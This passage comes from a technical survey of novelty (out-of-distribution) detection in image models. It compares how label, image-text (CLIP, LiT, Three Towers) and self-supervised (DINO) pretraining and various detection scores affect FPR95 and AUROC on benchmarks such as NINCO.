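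The best model on NINCO, which combined ImageNet-21k pretraining with the Mahalanobis distance, had an FPR95 of 28.5%. Models with the same pretraining had FPR95s between 43.3% and 61.7% when scored with the maximum logit. The ranking reversed on the synthetic images, where the maximum logit accepted at most 2.3% of images and the Mahalanobis distance accepted more than half on many models.

The weight decay during pretraining and the learning rate during fine-tuning accounted for most of these failures. The table groups the ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet-21k by these two settings and gives the range of FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance for each group. Each of the 27 pretrained checkpoints appears twice, once for each learning rate.

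| Weight decay | Learning rate | Models | NINCO | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14 | 28.5–41.9% | 0.0–1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 14 | 30.9–47.2% | 27.5–83.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 13 | 29.6–51.1% | 0.0–57.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 13 | 31.6–52.3% | 32.1–77.7% |

Every model fine-tuned at the higher learning rate failed on the synthetic images. Müller and Hein say that none of them accepted fewer than 30% of these images, although their results include one that accepted 27.5%. The lower learning rate fixed the problem only when weight decay had been high. With low weight decay, eight of the 13 models still accepted more than 18% of the synthetic images.

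Test accuracy is almost no help in detecting this. For 25 of the 27 checkpoints, accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the two learning rates. Two of the models had the same accuracy, 84.5%, and similar error rates on NINCO (31.9% and 33.1%), but the first accepted 0.0% of the synthetic images and the second accepted 58.5%. A developer who checked only accuracy and NINCO would have had little reason to prefer the first.

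Müller and Hein suggest that high weight decay gives the feature space a structure that suits the Mahalanobis distance, and that a low learning rate preserves it. They did not test this explanation directly, and differences in the length of feature vectors may be part of the cause. Their practical advice is to take checkpoints pretrained on ImageNet-21k with high weight decay, choose those with the highest pretraining accuracy, and fine-tune them at a low learning rate. Among models trained this way, pretraining accuracy predicted the error on NINCO well, with a rank correlation of −0.72. (A rank correlation of 1 or −1 means that one quantity orders the models exactly as the other does, or exactly in reverse.)

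The advice holds for the Mahalanobis distance but not for confidence-based scores. With the maximum logit, the higher learning rate gave a lower error on NINCO for 20 of the 27 checkpoints. A developer therefore needs to choose the score before fine-tuning, since a recipe that improves detection with one score can worsen it with the other.

### Does better classification mean better detection?

For the models trained only on ImageNet-1k, accuracy correlated strongly with maximum-logit detection performance on NINCO (rank correlation 0.88). Settings that improved accuracy, such as stronger data augmentation, usually improved detection as well. The correlation was weaker on the synthetic images. With the Mahalanobis distance, some of the most accurate models accepted more than 65% of them.

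The correlation holds among models with the same architecture and similar training, but not among the more varied backbones that Janiak and colleagues compared.

In their results, the effect of extra labels also depends on the training recipe. The table gives FPR95 averaged over five test sets (NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, OpenImages-O and Textures). "ViT" and "DeiT3" are both Vision Transformers trained on labels, but with different recipes.

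| Score | ViT, 1k only | ViT, 21k then 1k | DeiT3, 1k only | DeiT3, 21k then 1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 56.5% | 53.7% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Maximum logit | 50.4% | 40.7% | 59.2% | 64.3% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 50.0% | 47.7% | 47.5% | 37.0% |
| ViM | 53.0% | 36.1% | 47.2% | 37.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 45.7% | 35.7% | 43.3% | 37.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 44.9% | 37.6% | 40.8% | 36.6% |

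Pretraining on ImageNet-21k lowered the error of every distance-based score for both recipes. It also lowered the error of the two confidence-based scores for ViT, but raised it for DeiT3. Mislabelled ID images inflate these error rates, but every column uses the same test images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues made a more recent comparison and report the best of 21 scores for each backbone and test set. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet-1k labels, while the other three backbones were first trained on ImageNet-21k labels. The last column shows results on their own test set.

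| Backbone | NINCO | OpenImages-O | SSB-hard | 655 validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 44.9% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 32.0% | 9.7% | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 26.3% | 8.5% | 46.9% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 24.2% | 9.8% | 49.9% | 69.0% |

The three backbones with more labels did much better on the first three sets, but they are also newer designs with more than three times as many parameters as the ResNet-50. The ViT columns in the previous table are a cleaner test of the effect of labels, with a benefit of about ten points using the Mahalanobis distance. On the 655 validation images, the ViT-B/16 is only 11 points better than the ResNet-50, compared with 35 points on NINCO.

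Comparing models on a single score can be misleading. In *MahaVar* (2026), the plain Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 83.9% on a ResNet-50 and 56.3% on Swin-B, a Transformer, with ImageNet as ID. Scaling the feature vectors to unit length put the ResNet-50 slightly ahead, at 45.1% against 48.3%.

### Is fine-tuning necessary?

ImageNet-21k already includes the ImageNet-1k classes, so a backbone pretrained on it might not need fine-tuning. Müller and Hein tested this by applying the Mahalanobis distance to their 27 checkpoints before fine-tuning. FPR95 on NINCO ranged from 38.6% to 86.8%, and fine-tuning reduced it for every checkpoint at both learning rates. The best frozen checkpoint still did better on NINCO than any model trained only on ImageNet-1k, whichever detection score that model used. All the frozen checkpoints failed on the synthetic images, with error rates from 46.3%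 to 99.9%. Fine-tuning usually reduced these rates, but four checkpoints got worse at the higher learning rate.

Janiak and colleagues found that this conclusion depends on the score. The relative Mahalanobis distance gave the largest improvements on backbones without fine-tuning, and in some cases it brought an ImageNet-21k checkpoint level with or ahead of its fine-tuned version. This fits Ren and colleagues' conjecture about fine-tuning, because the relative distance cancels much of the irrelevant variation without any training. All five of Janiak and colleagues' test sets consist of photographs, so the result does not show that frozen checkpoints would pass the tests with noise and plain colours.

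## Contrastive image-text pretraining

Contrastive image-text pretraining uses captions instead of labels. Captions are cheaper because developers can collect them from the web along with the images. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million such pairs. A novelty detector can use the resulting backbone to compare an image with the written names of the ID classes, or it can use the image features alone, as with any other backbone. Comparing images with class names works well when the novel images are far from the ID data. The evidence on using image features alone is contradictory.

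### The training objective

CLIP's two encoders output vectors of the same size. Training scales all the vectors to unit length, so the dot product of an image vector and a caption vector is their cosine similarity. This is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, where $u_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $t_i$ that of its caption. The loss for image $i$ is

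$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{u_i^\top t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i^\top t_j/\tau}}$$

A second loss does the same for each caption over all the images in the batch, and training minimises the average of the two. The model learns the temperature $\tau$, and a lower $\tau$ makes small differences in cosine similarity matter more. Kossen, Collier and colleagues (2023) point out in *Three Towers* that these are ordinary classification losses for picking the correct match in a batch.

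The gradient makes the link to supervised pretraining clear. If $p_j$ is the softmax probability that caption $j$ belongs to image $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_j p_j t_j - t_i\Big)$$

This is the supervised gradient with caption vectors in place of class weights and an extra factor of $1/\tau$. Representing a teapot in the background helps the backbone match an image to the caption "a husky asleep beside a teapot", but it doesn't help it predict the label "husky".

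SigLIP, a later model from Google, also uses cosine similarity, but its loss classifies each image-caption pair separately as matching or not, instead of choosing among all the captions in the batch. In both models the loss depends on the image vector's direction but not its length, so training doesn't directly constrain the length before scaling.

### Scoring an image against class names

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced a score called maximum concept matching (MCM). For each of the $K$ ID classes, they write a prompt such as "this is a photo of a husky", and the text encoder turns it into a vector. They then compute the cosine similarity $s_c$ between the image and the prompt for each class $c$. With higher scores again meaning more novel, the score is

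$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = 1 - \max_c \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Ming and colleagues describe MCM as distance-based because the text vectors act as class prototypes. In this report's terms it is a confidence-based score, the maximum softmax probability of a classifier whose weights come from the class names. Computing the score requires no ID images or training, so one model can serve many tasks, but the operator still needs some ID images to set a threshold that accepts 95% of them.

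The temperature here can differ from the one CLIP learned, and Ming and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose the ID classes are huskies, malamutes (a similar sled dog) and teapots. The table gives made-up cosine similarities for three photographs, followed by three novelty scores.

| Photograph | husky | malamute | teapot | Negative highest cosine | MCM, $\tau = 1$ | MCM, $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
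| Teapot (ID) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.643 | 0.0001 |
| Husky (ID) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.649 | 0.269 |
| Garden (novel) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.661 | 0.156 |

The highest cosine alone makes the garden look less novel than the teapot. At a temperature of 0.01, which is about where CLIP's training ends, MCM mostly compares the best match with the runner-up. The husky is nearly tied with "malamute", so it looks more novel than the garden. Only at a temperature of 1 does the garden get the highest score. The exponentials are then almost linear, because the cosines are small, and the score is approximately

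$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx 1 - \frac{1}{K}\big(1 + s_{\max} - \bar s\big)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average similarity over all the class names. An image therefore counts as familiar if its best match is well above its average match. The scores are all close together, but detection depends only on their order.

For ordinary classifiers, the softmax often makes detection worse, which is why researchers introduced the maximum logit and energy scores. Ming and colleagues argue that CLIP is different because of its loss. Training on labels pushes the correct logit far above the others, and the softmax exaggerates the model's confidence. CLIP's cosine similarities are much more uniform across class names, especially for novel images, so the softmax helps by magnifying small gaps.

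They also prove that, above a certain temperature, MCM accepts no more novel images than the highest cosine does. The proof assumes that, for every novel image, the second-highest cosine exceeds the average cosine of all classes except the best match by less than a constant $\delta$. The required temperature rises with $\delta$. The assumption is reasonable for the garden but less so for a wolf when the ID classes include several dog breeds, since many of those breeds will match it well and the other classes will not.

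Ming and colleagues tested a CLIP ViT-B/16 on novel images from iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scenes, SUN and Places. Average FPR95 was 0.08% with car models as the ID classes, 1.7% with pet breeds and 7.1% with bird species. These results are less impressive than they look, because a detector for car models only had to reject plants, scenery and textures. With ImageNet classes, FPR95 was 0.33% for ten classes and 32.6% for a hundred. With more classes, there are more names a novel image could match, and Ming and colleagues note that the highest cosine similarity of ID images also tends to be lower.

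With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, MCM reached an average AUROC of 91.5%, matching or exceeding some detectors fine-tuned for the task. On a harder test, where the novel classes resembled the ID classes (as wolves resemble dogs), its AUROC was 13.1 points higher than that of a common baseline that uses only image features.

### Adding the names of the novel classes

Fort and colleagues had earlier given CLIP the names of the novel classes as well. They applied the softmax to the known and novel names together and counted an image as novel if the known names had a low total probability. In the example above, if we add "garden" to the list and its cosine with the garden photograph is 0.31, the known names have a total probability of only 2% at a temperature of 0.01.

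The table gives the AUROC of a CLIP ViT-B/32 without fine-tuning, both with and without the names of the novel classes. For house numbers, the only novel name was the word "number".

| ID data | Novel data | Known names only | Known and novel names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 93.05% | 99.67% |
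| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 96.90% | 99.95% |

The first two rows have the same AUROC in the last column because both lists are in the softmax. An image's probability of being novel in one direction is therefore its probability of being known in the other, so swapping the datasets doesn't change the AUROC. The task becomes ordinary classification, in which every test image belongs to one of 110 named classes. This is easier than novelty detection, where the detector has to reject things that nobody listed. Ming and colleagues also object to this setup, because operators often can't anticipate what the novel inputs will be.

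Even with the names of the novel classes, CLIP did not beat Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-B (95.5%), which had no information about those classes. Without fine-tuning, their R50+ViT-B needed three to ten example images of each novel class to match the AUROC of CLIP with names. This comparison is rough because the backbones differ.

### LiT and Three Towers

Contrastive image-text training can make use of a pretrained image model. LiT (locked-image text tuning) freezes an image classifier pretrained on labels and trains only a text encoder to match its features. Three Towers (Kossen et al.) trains both an image encoder and a text encoder from scratch, but adds a frozen, label-pretrained image model as a third "tower". Its loss averages three contrastive losses, which align images with captions, images with the third tower, and captions with the third tower. Only the two trained encoders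 are used after training.

Kossen and colleagues compared both methods with a CLIP-style model trained from scratch. They trained all three on WebLI, which has 10 billion image-caption pairs. The frozen models had been pretrained on either ImageNet-21k or JFT-3B, a much larger private Google dataset. For zero-shot detection, they used the maximum softmax probability over the names of the ID classes, which is MCM with the temperature learned in training. They used CIFAR-100, textures, scenes and house numbers as OOD data for CIFAR-10, and scenes as OOD data for ImageNet-1k.

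LiT generally did better than Three Towers, which consistently beat the model trained from scratch. Three Towers caught up with LiT as the models grew. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, both had AUROCs above 95% at size L. At sizes L and g (the largest), Three Towers had a lower FPR95 than LiT with JFT pretraining on two of the CIFAR-10 tests. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, LiT had an AUROC of about 98% at every size, so larger models had little room to improve.

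The pretraining data mattered less for detection than for classification. LiT with ImageNet-21k sometimes beat LiT with JFT, for example at telling CIFAR-10 images from scenes. Kossen and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-21k already covers what is in CIFAR-10, and that using CIFAR-10 as the ID data favours LiT in general. Their classification results support this. With ten training images per class, a linear classifier on the ImageNet-21k features reached 83.4% accuracy on bird species, compared with 53.4% for the model trained from scratch. On car models, the ImageNet-21k features reached only 41.9%, compared with 81.5% for the model trained from scratch, because ImageNet-21k has hundreds of bird labels but no car brands. LiT would probably also do poorly at detecting an unfamiliar car among known ones, though they did not test this.

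These results are only indirect evidence that size helps, because the two larger models also processed the images in finer detail. The four models were S/32, B/32, L/16 and g/14, where the number is the width of an image patch in pixels.

### The conflict over image features

A detector can also apply the scores from the earlier sections to CLIP's image features, without the text encoder. Ming and colleagues found the Mahalanobis distance on image features far less competitive than MCM. Researchers have reported opposite results on whether fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k fixes this, as it did for the ImageNet-21k checkpoints.

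The 74 CLIP models in Müller and Hein's comparison were all fine-tuned versions of one ViT-B/32. On these models, distance-based scores did not improve on confidence-based ones and often had an FPR95 above 90%. The maximum logit worked best, followed closely by energy, and many models accepted none of the synthetic images when scored this way. Among the scores that use the features directly, only ReAct worked reasonably well. Some ImageNet-21k checkpoints reached an FPR95 of about 40% on NINCO without fine-tuning, which no score achieved on any of the CLIP models. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's cosine-based loss gives the features a structure that does not suit distance scores.

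Janiak and colleagues tested three other CLIP checkpoints and found the reverse. All three were pretrained on LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion image-caption pairs. One ViT-B/16 was fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1k. Another ViT-B/16 and a ViT-L/14 were fine-tuned first on ImageNet-12k, which has about 12,000 categories, and then on ImageNet-1k. The table gives FPR95 on NINCO.

| Score | ViT-B/16, 1k only | ViT-B/16, 12k then 1k | ViT-L/14, 12k then 1k |
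|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 59.2% | 49.2% | 45.4% |
| Maximum logit | 79.4% | 68.5% | 59.1% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 46.6% | 39.1% | 33.7% |
| ViM | 54.9% | 35.4% | 32.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 47.6% | 37.9% | 32.0% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 45.5% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 44.6% | 37.3% | 29.9% |

Every distance-based score beats both confidence-based scores on every checkpoint. The maximum logit, which was the best score in Müller and Hein's tests, is the worst here.

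The choice of test set does not explain the conflict. Averaged over five OOD sets, the second checkpoint has an FPR95 between 27.8% and 33.5% with ViM and the distance scores, and about 50% with the two confidence scores. The pattern is the same on NINCO alone, which Müller and Hein also used. They found that CLIP models did significantly worse on NINCO with the Mahalanobis distance than models of similar accuracy trained only on ImageNet-1k. Janiak and colleagues found that the directly fine-tuned CLIP model did better than a ViT trained only on ImageNet-1k (47.6% against 55.7%), but the CLIP model is also the more accurate classifier. None of these results cover synthetic images.

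The extra stage of labelled training on ImageNet-12k does not explain the lead of distance scores either, because they were already ahead on the checkpoint that skipped it. The stage lowered the error of every score, by about 10 points for the Mahalanobis distance and 11 for the maximum logit, but it did not change which kind of score suits a CLIP backbone.

Lack of normalisation seems to explain only a small part of these failures. CLIP's loss ignores the length of the image vector while the Mahalanobis distance depends on it, but scaling the features to unit length improved all three checkpoints by only one to four points. Vector length also can't account for the failures in Müller and Hein's tests, since their nearest-neighbour score already uses unit-length vectors. That score failed completely on the "souped" models, whose weights are averages of several fine-tuned models.

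This leaves the checkpoints themselves, which differ in at least three respects:

- **Patch size.** A ViT-B/32 divides a 224-pixel image into 49 patches, and a ViT-B/16 divides it into 196.
- **Pretraining data.** Müller and Hein's models started from OpenAI's CLIP, while the other three started from LAION-2B.
- **Fine-tuning recipe.** Müller and Hein's models came from a study that varied data augmentation, label smoothing, learning rate and the number of epochs.

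The recipe seems the most likely cause of the reversal in the confidence scores, since the two supervised ViTs trained on the same ImageNet-21k labels with different recipes also differed by more than 20 points with the maximum logit. The cause is less clear for the distance scores. Distances commonly failed across the 74 models even though their fine-tuning varied widely, which suggests that something in the shared ViT-B/32 checkpoint is responsible. Neither comparison changes one factor at a time, so neither can establish the cause.

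The 74 models share one pretrained checkpoint, so they are strong evidence about that checkpoint but weak evidence about CLIP pretraining in general. Janiak and colleagues' three models cover two architectures but only one pretraining dataset. A developer who fine-tunes a CLIP backbone should therefore test both kinds of score on their own checkpoint, with synthetic images as well as photographs.

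In the table, larger CLIP models also seem to detect novelty better. The ViT-L/14 had a lower error on NINCO than the ViT-B/16 with the same labelled stages, whichever score was used. The gap was 9.4 points with the maximum logit but 2.6 with the unit-length Mahalanobis distance. Averaged over the five OOD sets, the gap with the Mahalanobis distance was only 0.7 points (27.8% against 27.1%). The larger model also received images at 336 pixels instead of 224, so the effect of size alone may be even smaller.

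## Self-supervised pretraining by contrast and self-distillation

Self-supervised pretraining uses only images, so it does not depend on what labels or captions mention. Frozen features from two self-supervised models, Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, detect novel photographs better than frozen CLIP features. On one hard test, a frozen DINOv3 comes within two points of fine-tuned networks. Some self-supervised models still do badly on novel images that look nothing like the ID data.

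### Contrastive learning

SimCLR, which Google researchers published in 2020, is the simplest contrastive method. Each training step starts with a batch of $N$ images. The method makes two altered copies, or views, of each image by cropping it at random, changing its colours and sometimes blurring it. The backbone turns all $2N$ views into vectors, and a small extra network, which developers discard after training, maps them into the space where the loss applies. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the unit-length vectors of two views of the same image, the loss for view $i$ is

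$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{u_i^\top u_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{u_i^\top u_k/\tau}}$$

This is CLIP's image loss with a second view in place of the caption. It is also a classification loss in which every image is its own class. With 4,096 images in a batch, the network must find each view's partner among 8,191 candidates. The gradient moves $u_i$ towards its partner and away from the other views, most strongly from those it already resembles. The loss pushes apart two photographs of huskies in the same batch, whereas a label loss would pull them together.

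MoCo v3 (2021) adapts the idea to Vision Transformers. It keeps two copies of the encoder and trains only one by gradient descent. The other's weights are a running average of the trained copy's, so they change slowly. The trained copy has to match its vector for one view to the averaged copy's vector for the other view, and the slow changes give it a steadier target.

### Self-distillation

DINO, which Meta published in 2021, drops the comparison with other images. It also uses a trained network (the student) and a running average of it (the teacher). Both end in a layer with tens of thousands of outputs, which act like scores for classes that nobody has defined. Let $g^s$ and $g^t$ be the outputs of the student and the teacher for two different views of an image. The loss is

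$$L = -\sum_k p^t_k \log p^s_k, \qquad p^s = \mathrm{softmax}(g^s/\tau_s), \qquad p^t = \mathrm{softmax}\big((g^t - c)/\tau_t\big)$$

The teacher's probabilities serve as the label. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones. A student given a crop of a dog's ear is therefore trained to output what the teacher outputs for a crop showing most of the dog.

Without other images to push away, both networks could reach a low loss by giving the same output for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting $c$, the teacher's average output over recent images, and by using a low temperature $\tau_t$. Suppose there are three outputs, the teacher's values for a photograph are $(0.5, 0.3, 0.1)$, the average is $(0.5, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $\tau_t$ is 0.04. Without the subtraction, the first output would have a probability of 99%, as it would for most other images. Subtracting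 the average leaves $(0, 0.1, 0)$, which gives probabilities of 7%, 86% and 7%, so the target reflects how this photograph differs from the average one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities would be about 32%, 36% and 32%, and the student could nearly match them without looking at the image.

DINOv2 adds a loss for individual patches. It hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's output for each hidden patch. Its training set, LVD-142M, has 142 million curated images. DINOv3 uses 1.7 billion images and a teacher with about 7 billion parameters. According to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026), DINOv3 also adds Gram anchoring, which keeps patch features from degrading during long training. This loss holds the similarities between an image's patches close to those from an earlier stage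 of training.

### Why the features keep fine detail

In the cats and dogs example, the label loss did not train the backbone to preserve $z_2$, the feature needed to detect that point A is novel. A contrastive loss does, because it separates individual images, and two cats at $(2, 0.2)$ and $(2, -0.2)$ differ only in that feature.

Captions preserve more information than labels, but one caption can fit many photographs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that CLIP has difficulty distinguishing closely related classes because its text describes the image as a whole and its loss does not reward local detail. They credit DINOv2's advantage to its patch loss, which rewards local detail, and to its image-level loss, which makes the features of different images easier to tell apart. They did not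 train a version without the patch loss, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Self-supervised training also discards information that the random alterations change. If $z_2$ measured colour and the training views had random colour changes, two views of the same cat would have different values of $z_2$, and the loss would train the backbone to ignore colour.

Object detection gives some independent evidence of local detail, because a detector has to locate each object as well as name it. *DINOv3* (2025) trained an object detector with 100 million parameters on top of the frozen backbone. The detector matched or beat the best earlier systems, the smallest of which had more than 300 million trained parameters. This evidence is indirect for novelty detection, because object detectors read the features of many patches, whereas most novelty detectors use one vector for the whole image.

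### Frozen backbones compared

Zhao and colleagues compared six frozen ViT-B backbones with ImageNet-1k as the ID data: DINO, DINOv2, MAE (a masked autoencoder), SigLIP, OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP). They scored DINO, DINOv2 and MAE with nearest neighbours. For the three image-text models, they reported the best of four scores: nearest neighbours, maximum softmax, maximum logit and energy.

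DINOv2 had an average FPR95 of 29.3% over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, compared with 54.2% for SigLIP, and it also beat the other four models. However, the four scores did not include MCM, which compares images with class names. Zhao and colleagues report MCM for CLIP separately, and it did better than the scores that use a classifier. The table shows some of their results, with SUN and Places averaged as "scenes". NegPrompt is a CLIP-based detector that learns extra text prompts from ID images.

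| Backbone and score | iNaturalist | Scenes | Textures | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 3.0% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2, maximum softmax | 9.1% | 51.0% | 52.3% | 40.9% |
| CLIP, maximum logit | 60.9% | 50.2% | 52.3% | 53.4% |
| CLIP, MCM | 30.9% | 41.1% | 57.8% | 42.7% |
| CLIP, NegPrompt | 6.3% | 25.2% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

DINOv2 leads MCM by 13 points, about half its lead over SigLIP. NegPrompt does better than DINOv2 on average, but only because of its results on scene images. Many Places images contain ImageNet objects, so a high error there is partly due to the test set. On iNaturalist, which has almost no such overlap, DINOv2 has the lowest error in the table.

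Zhao and colleagues also used two harder sets, NINCO and ImageNet-O. Rozumnyi and colleagues describe ImageNet-O as containing images from outside the ImageNet-1k classes that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of them. Zhao and colleagues report an average FPR95 on the two sets of 8.9% for DINOv2 and 77.2% for SigLIP.

The 8.9% is doubtful. It appears only in the running text, and none of the paper's tables covers these two sets. It would mean that the error on the hard sets is less than a third of the error on the standard ones. It would also be surprisingly low compared with EVA02-L, a larger, fine-tuned backbone whose best FPR95 on NINCO is 16.9%. If DINOv2 matched that on NINCO, its FPR95 on ImageNet-O would have to be 0.9% for the two to average 8.9%.

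DINOv2's ranking above SigLIP is more credible than the reported number. Zhao and colleagues report that DINOv2's error is 49.9 points lower than NegPrompt's on the same two sets. NegPrompt's error cannot exceed 100%, so if that gap is right, DINOv2's error is at most about 50%, well below SigLIP's 77.2%.

In a second experiment, this one reported with full results, DINOv2 also did better on closely related classes. The ID data were 1,000 random classes from OpenImages, a large set of varied photographs. One novel set contained 1,000 other random classes, and another contained only classes from the same broader categories as the ID classes. With nearest neighbours, DINOv2 had an FPR95 of 8.2% on the random classes and 17.2% on the related ones, compared with 9.9% and 29.9% for the best CLIP-based detector on each set. DINOv2's advantage was small for the random classes and about 13 points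 for the related ones, as expected from the argument about fine detail.

### Near and far inputs

Barkley and colleagues compared three generations of DINO with a ViT-B pretrained with labels. They froze all four backbones and used the label-free Mahalanobis distance. On seven of their nine pairs of small-image datasets, every backbone had an AUROC of at least 99.6%. The table shows the other two pairs, both with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

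| Frozen ViT-B | CIFAR-100 novel (near) | House numbers novel (far) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 89.5% | 76.1% |
| DINOv2 | 95.2% | 82.9% |
| DINOv3 | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Pretrained on labels | 86.9% | 94.2% |

All three self-supervised backbones beat the label-pretrained one on the near-OOD test. But DINO and DINOv2 did far worse than the label-pretrained backbone on house numbers, which should be easy. DINOv2 did even worse with a second detector, ReSCOPED (69.8%), so the distance score is not the cause. Barkley and colleagues do not explain the failure. It resembles the failure of the supervised models that did well on NINCO but accepted noise.

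The newest model is not always the best, either. DINOv3 fixed the house numbers but was three points worse than DINOv2 on CIFAR-100.

### Frozen or fine-tuned?

Fort and colleagues reached 96% AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as novel, but this depended on fine-tuning with the CIFAR-100 labels. Barkley and colleagues repeated the test without labels, using a frozen DINOv3 ViT-L, and ReSCOPED reached 94.3%.

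ReSCOPED measures whether a feature vector is typical of the ID data. If $p(z)$ is the density of ID features and $s(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z)$ is the gradient of its logarithm, the detector computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla_z s(z))}$$

The numerator measures how steeply the log-density changes at $z$, and the denominator measures how sharply it curves. For $d$ independent standard Gaussian features, $s(z) = -z$ and $T(z) = \lVert z \rVert^2 / d$, which is close to 1 for nearly all ID inputs when $d$ is large. $T(z)$ is unusually high for a vector far from the centre and unusually low for one at the centre, whereas the label-free Mahalanobis distance gives the centre the lowest novelty score.

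Real features are not Gaussian, so Barkley and colleagues estimate $s$ by training a small network, with about 8 million parameters, to remove noise from ID feature vectors. Training takes about two minutes on one GPU. They then record the values of $T$ on the ID training data and score a new input by how improbable its value of $T$ is. They chose the noise level on a separate task, telling house numbers from faces, so they did not tune it to the CIFAR test.

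Frozen features now nearly match fine-tuned ones, but with a larger backbone. In the other direction, with CIFAR-10 as ID, the frozen DINOv3 ViT-L had an AUROC of 97.0% with the label-free Mahalanobis distance, against 98.4% for Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-B, so it misranked about twice as many ID-OOD pairs. At ViT-B size, the frozen DINOv2 was three points behind the fine-tuned model and the frozen DINOv3 was six points behind.

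However, a frozen model with good pretraining can outperform a fine-tuned one. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the frozen DINOv3 ViT-L beats Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned DINO ViT-B (88.8%) by more than five points. DINOv3 ViT-L is larger and learned from far more images, so this comparison does not separate the effects of the objective, the data and the size.

Zhao and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing the same DINOv2 ViT-B before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. Fine-tuning raised its classification accuracy from 81.7% to 86.0%. The table gives the average FPR95 over their four standard sets.

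| Score | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 29.3% | 28.3% |
| Maximum softmax | 40.9% | 48.1% |
| Maximum logit | 41.7% | 46.2% |
| Energy | 52.0% | 52.3% |

They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning harms detection, because the nearest-neighbour error rose on three of the four sets. It rose from 3.0% to 5.7% on iNaturalist, but by only half a point on SUN and Places, which is about the sampling error for a set of 10,000 images. On Textures it fell from 35.3% to 28.0%. Average AUROC fell slightly, from 92.7% to 92.2%, so fine-tuning made little overall difference to nearest-neighbour detection. The harm is clearer for the maximum softmax and the maximum logit, even though the fine-tuned model is the better classifier.

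A more elaborate kind of fine-tuning did help. Zhao and colleagues grouped the thousand classes by similarity and gave each group its own copy of the last Transformer block. A small router sends each image to one copy, which learns to classify images from its own group and reject those from other groups. They also trained on blends of two images, using milder blends for classes that the backbone already separated well. The two changes together lowered average FPR95 from 29.3% to 17.0%, and each alone lowered it to about 23%. Blending without a penalty on the length of the feature vectors raised it to 30.4%, because the vectors grew during training.

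The results on CIFAR and ImageNet may differ because of the images themselves. CIFAR photographs are tiny and become blurry when enlarged to the size a backbone expects, so fine-tuning can adapt the model to an unfamiliar kind of image. ImageNet photographs are much closer to DINOv2's training images. Neither group tested this explanation.

Good near-OOD detection therefore no longer requires fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still helps label-pretrained checkpoints, at least with the plain Mahalanobis distance, as Müller and Hein found for all 27 of theirs. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning improves classification but not detection, and improving both requires a specialised recipe. Whether DINOv3 would benefit from fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 is unknown, because Barkley and colleagues only used it frozen.

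Frozen features also did relatively well on the 655 novel images from ImageNet's own validation set. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers on these images, and the frozen DINOv3-7B had the lowest error, although six of the other seven had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The novelty score that worked best for DINOv3-7B was the relative Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features, but even with this score the model accepted most of the novel images as known.

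### A check on medical images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from everyday photographs, but *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2024) compared eight self-supervised methods on 11 sets of medical images, including X-rays, CT scans and tissue slides. For each method, the study trained a separate backbone on each set and treated the other ten as novel, which made 110 tests per method, all with the Mahalanobis distance. With a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, MoCo v3 and NNCLR had the best average AUROC. NNCLR is a contrastive method that pairs an image with the nearest neighbour of its other view.

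DINO's lead on photographs therefore does not carry over to every setting, but contrastive methods do not always do better either. On a higher-resolution set of CT scans, MoCo v3 reached an AUROC of 93%, DINO 91% and SimCLR 82%. The gap between the two contrastive methods, MoCo v3 and SimCLR, was larger than the gap between MoCo v3 and DINO, so the details of a training recipe can matter more than the choice between contrast and self-distillation.

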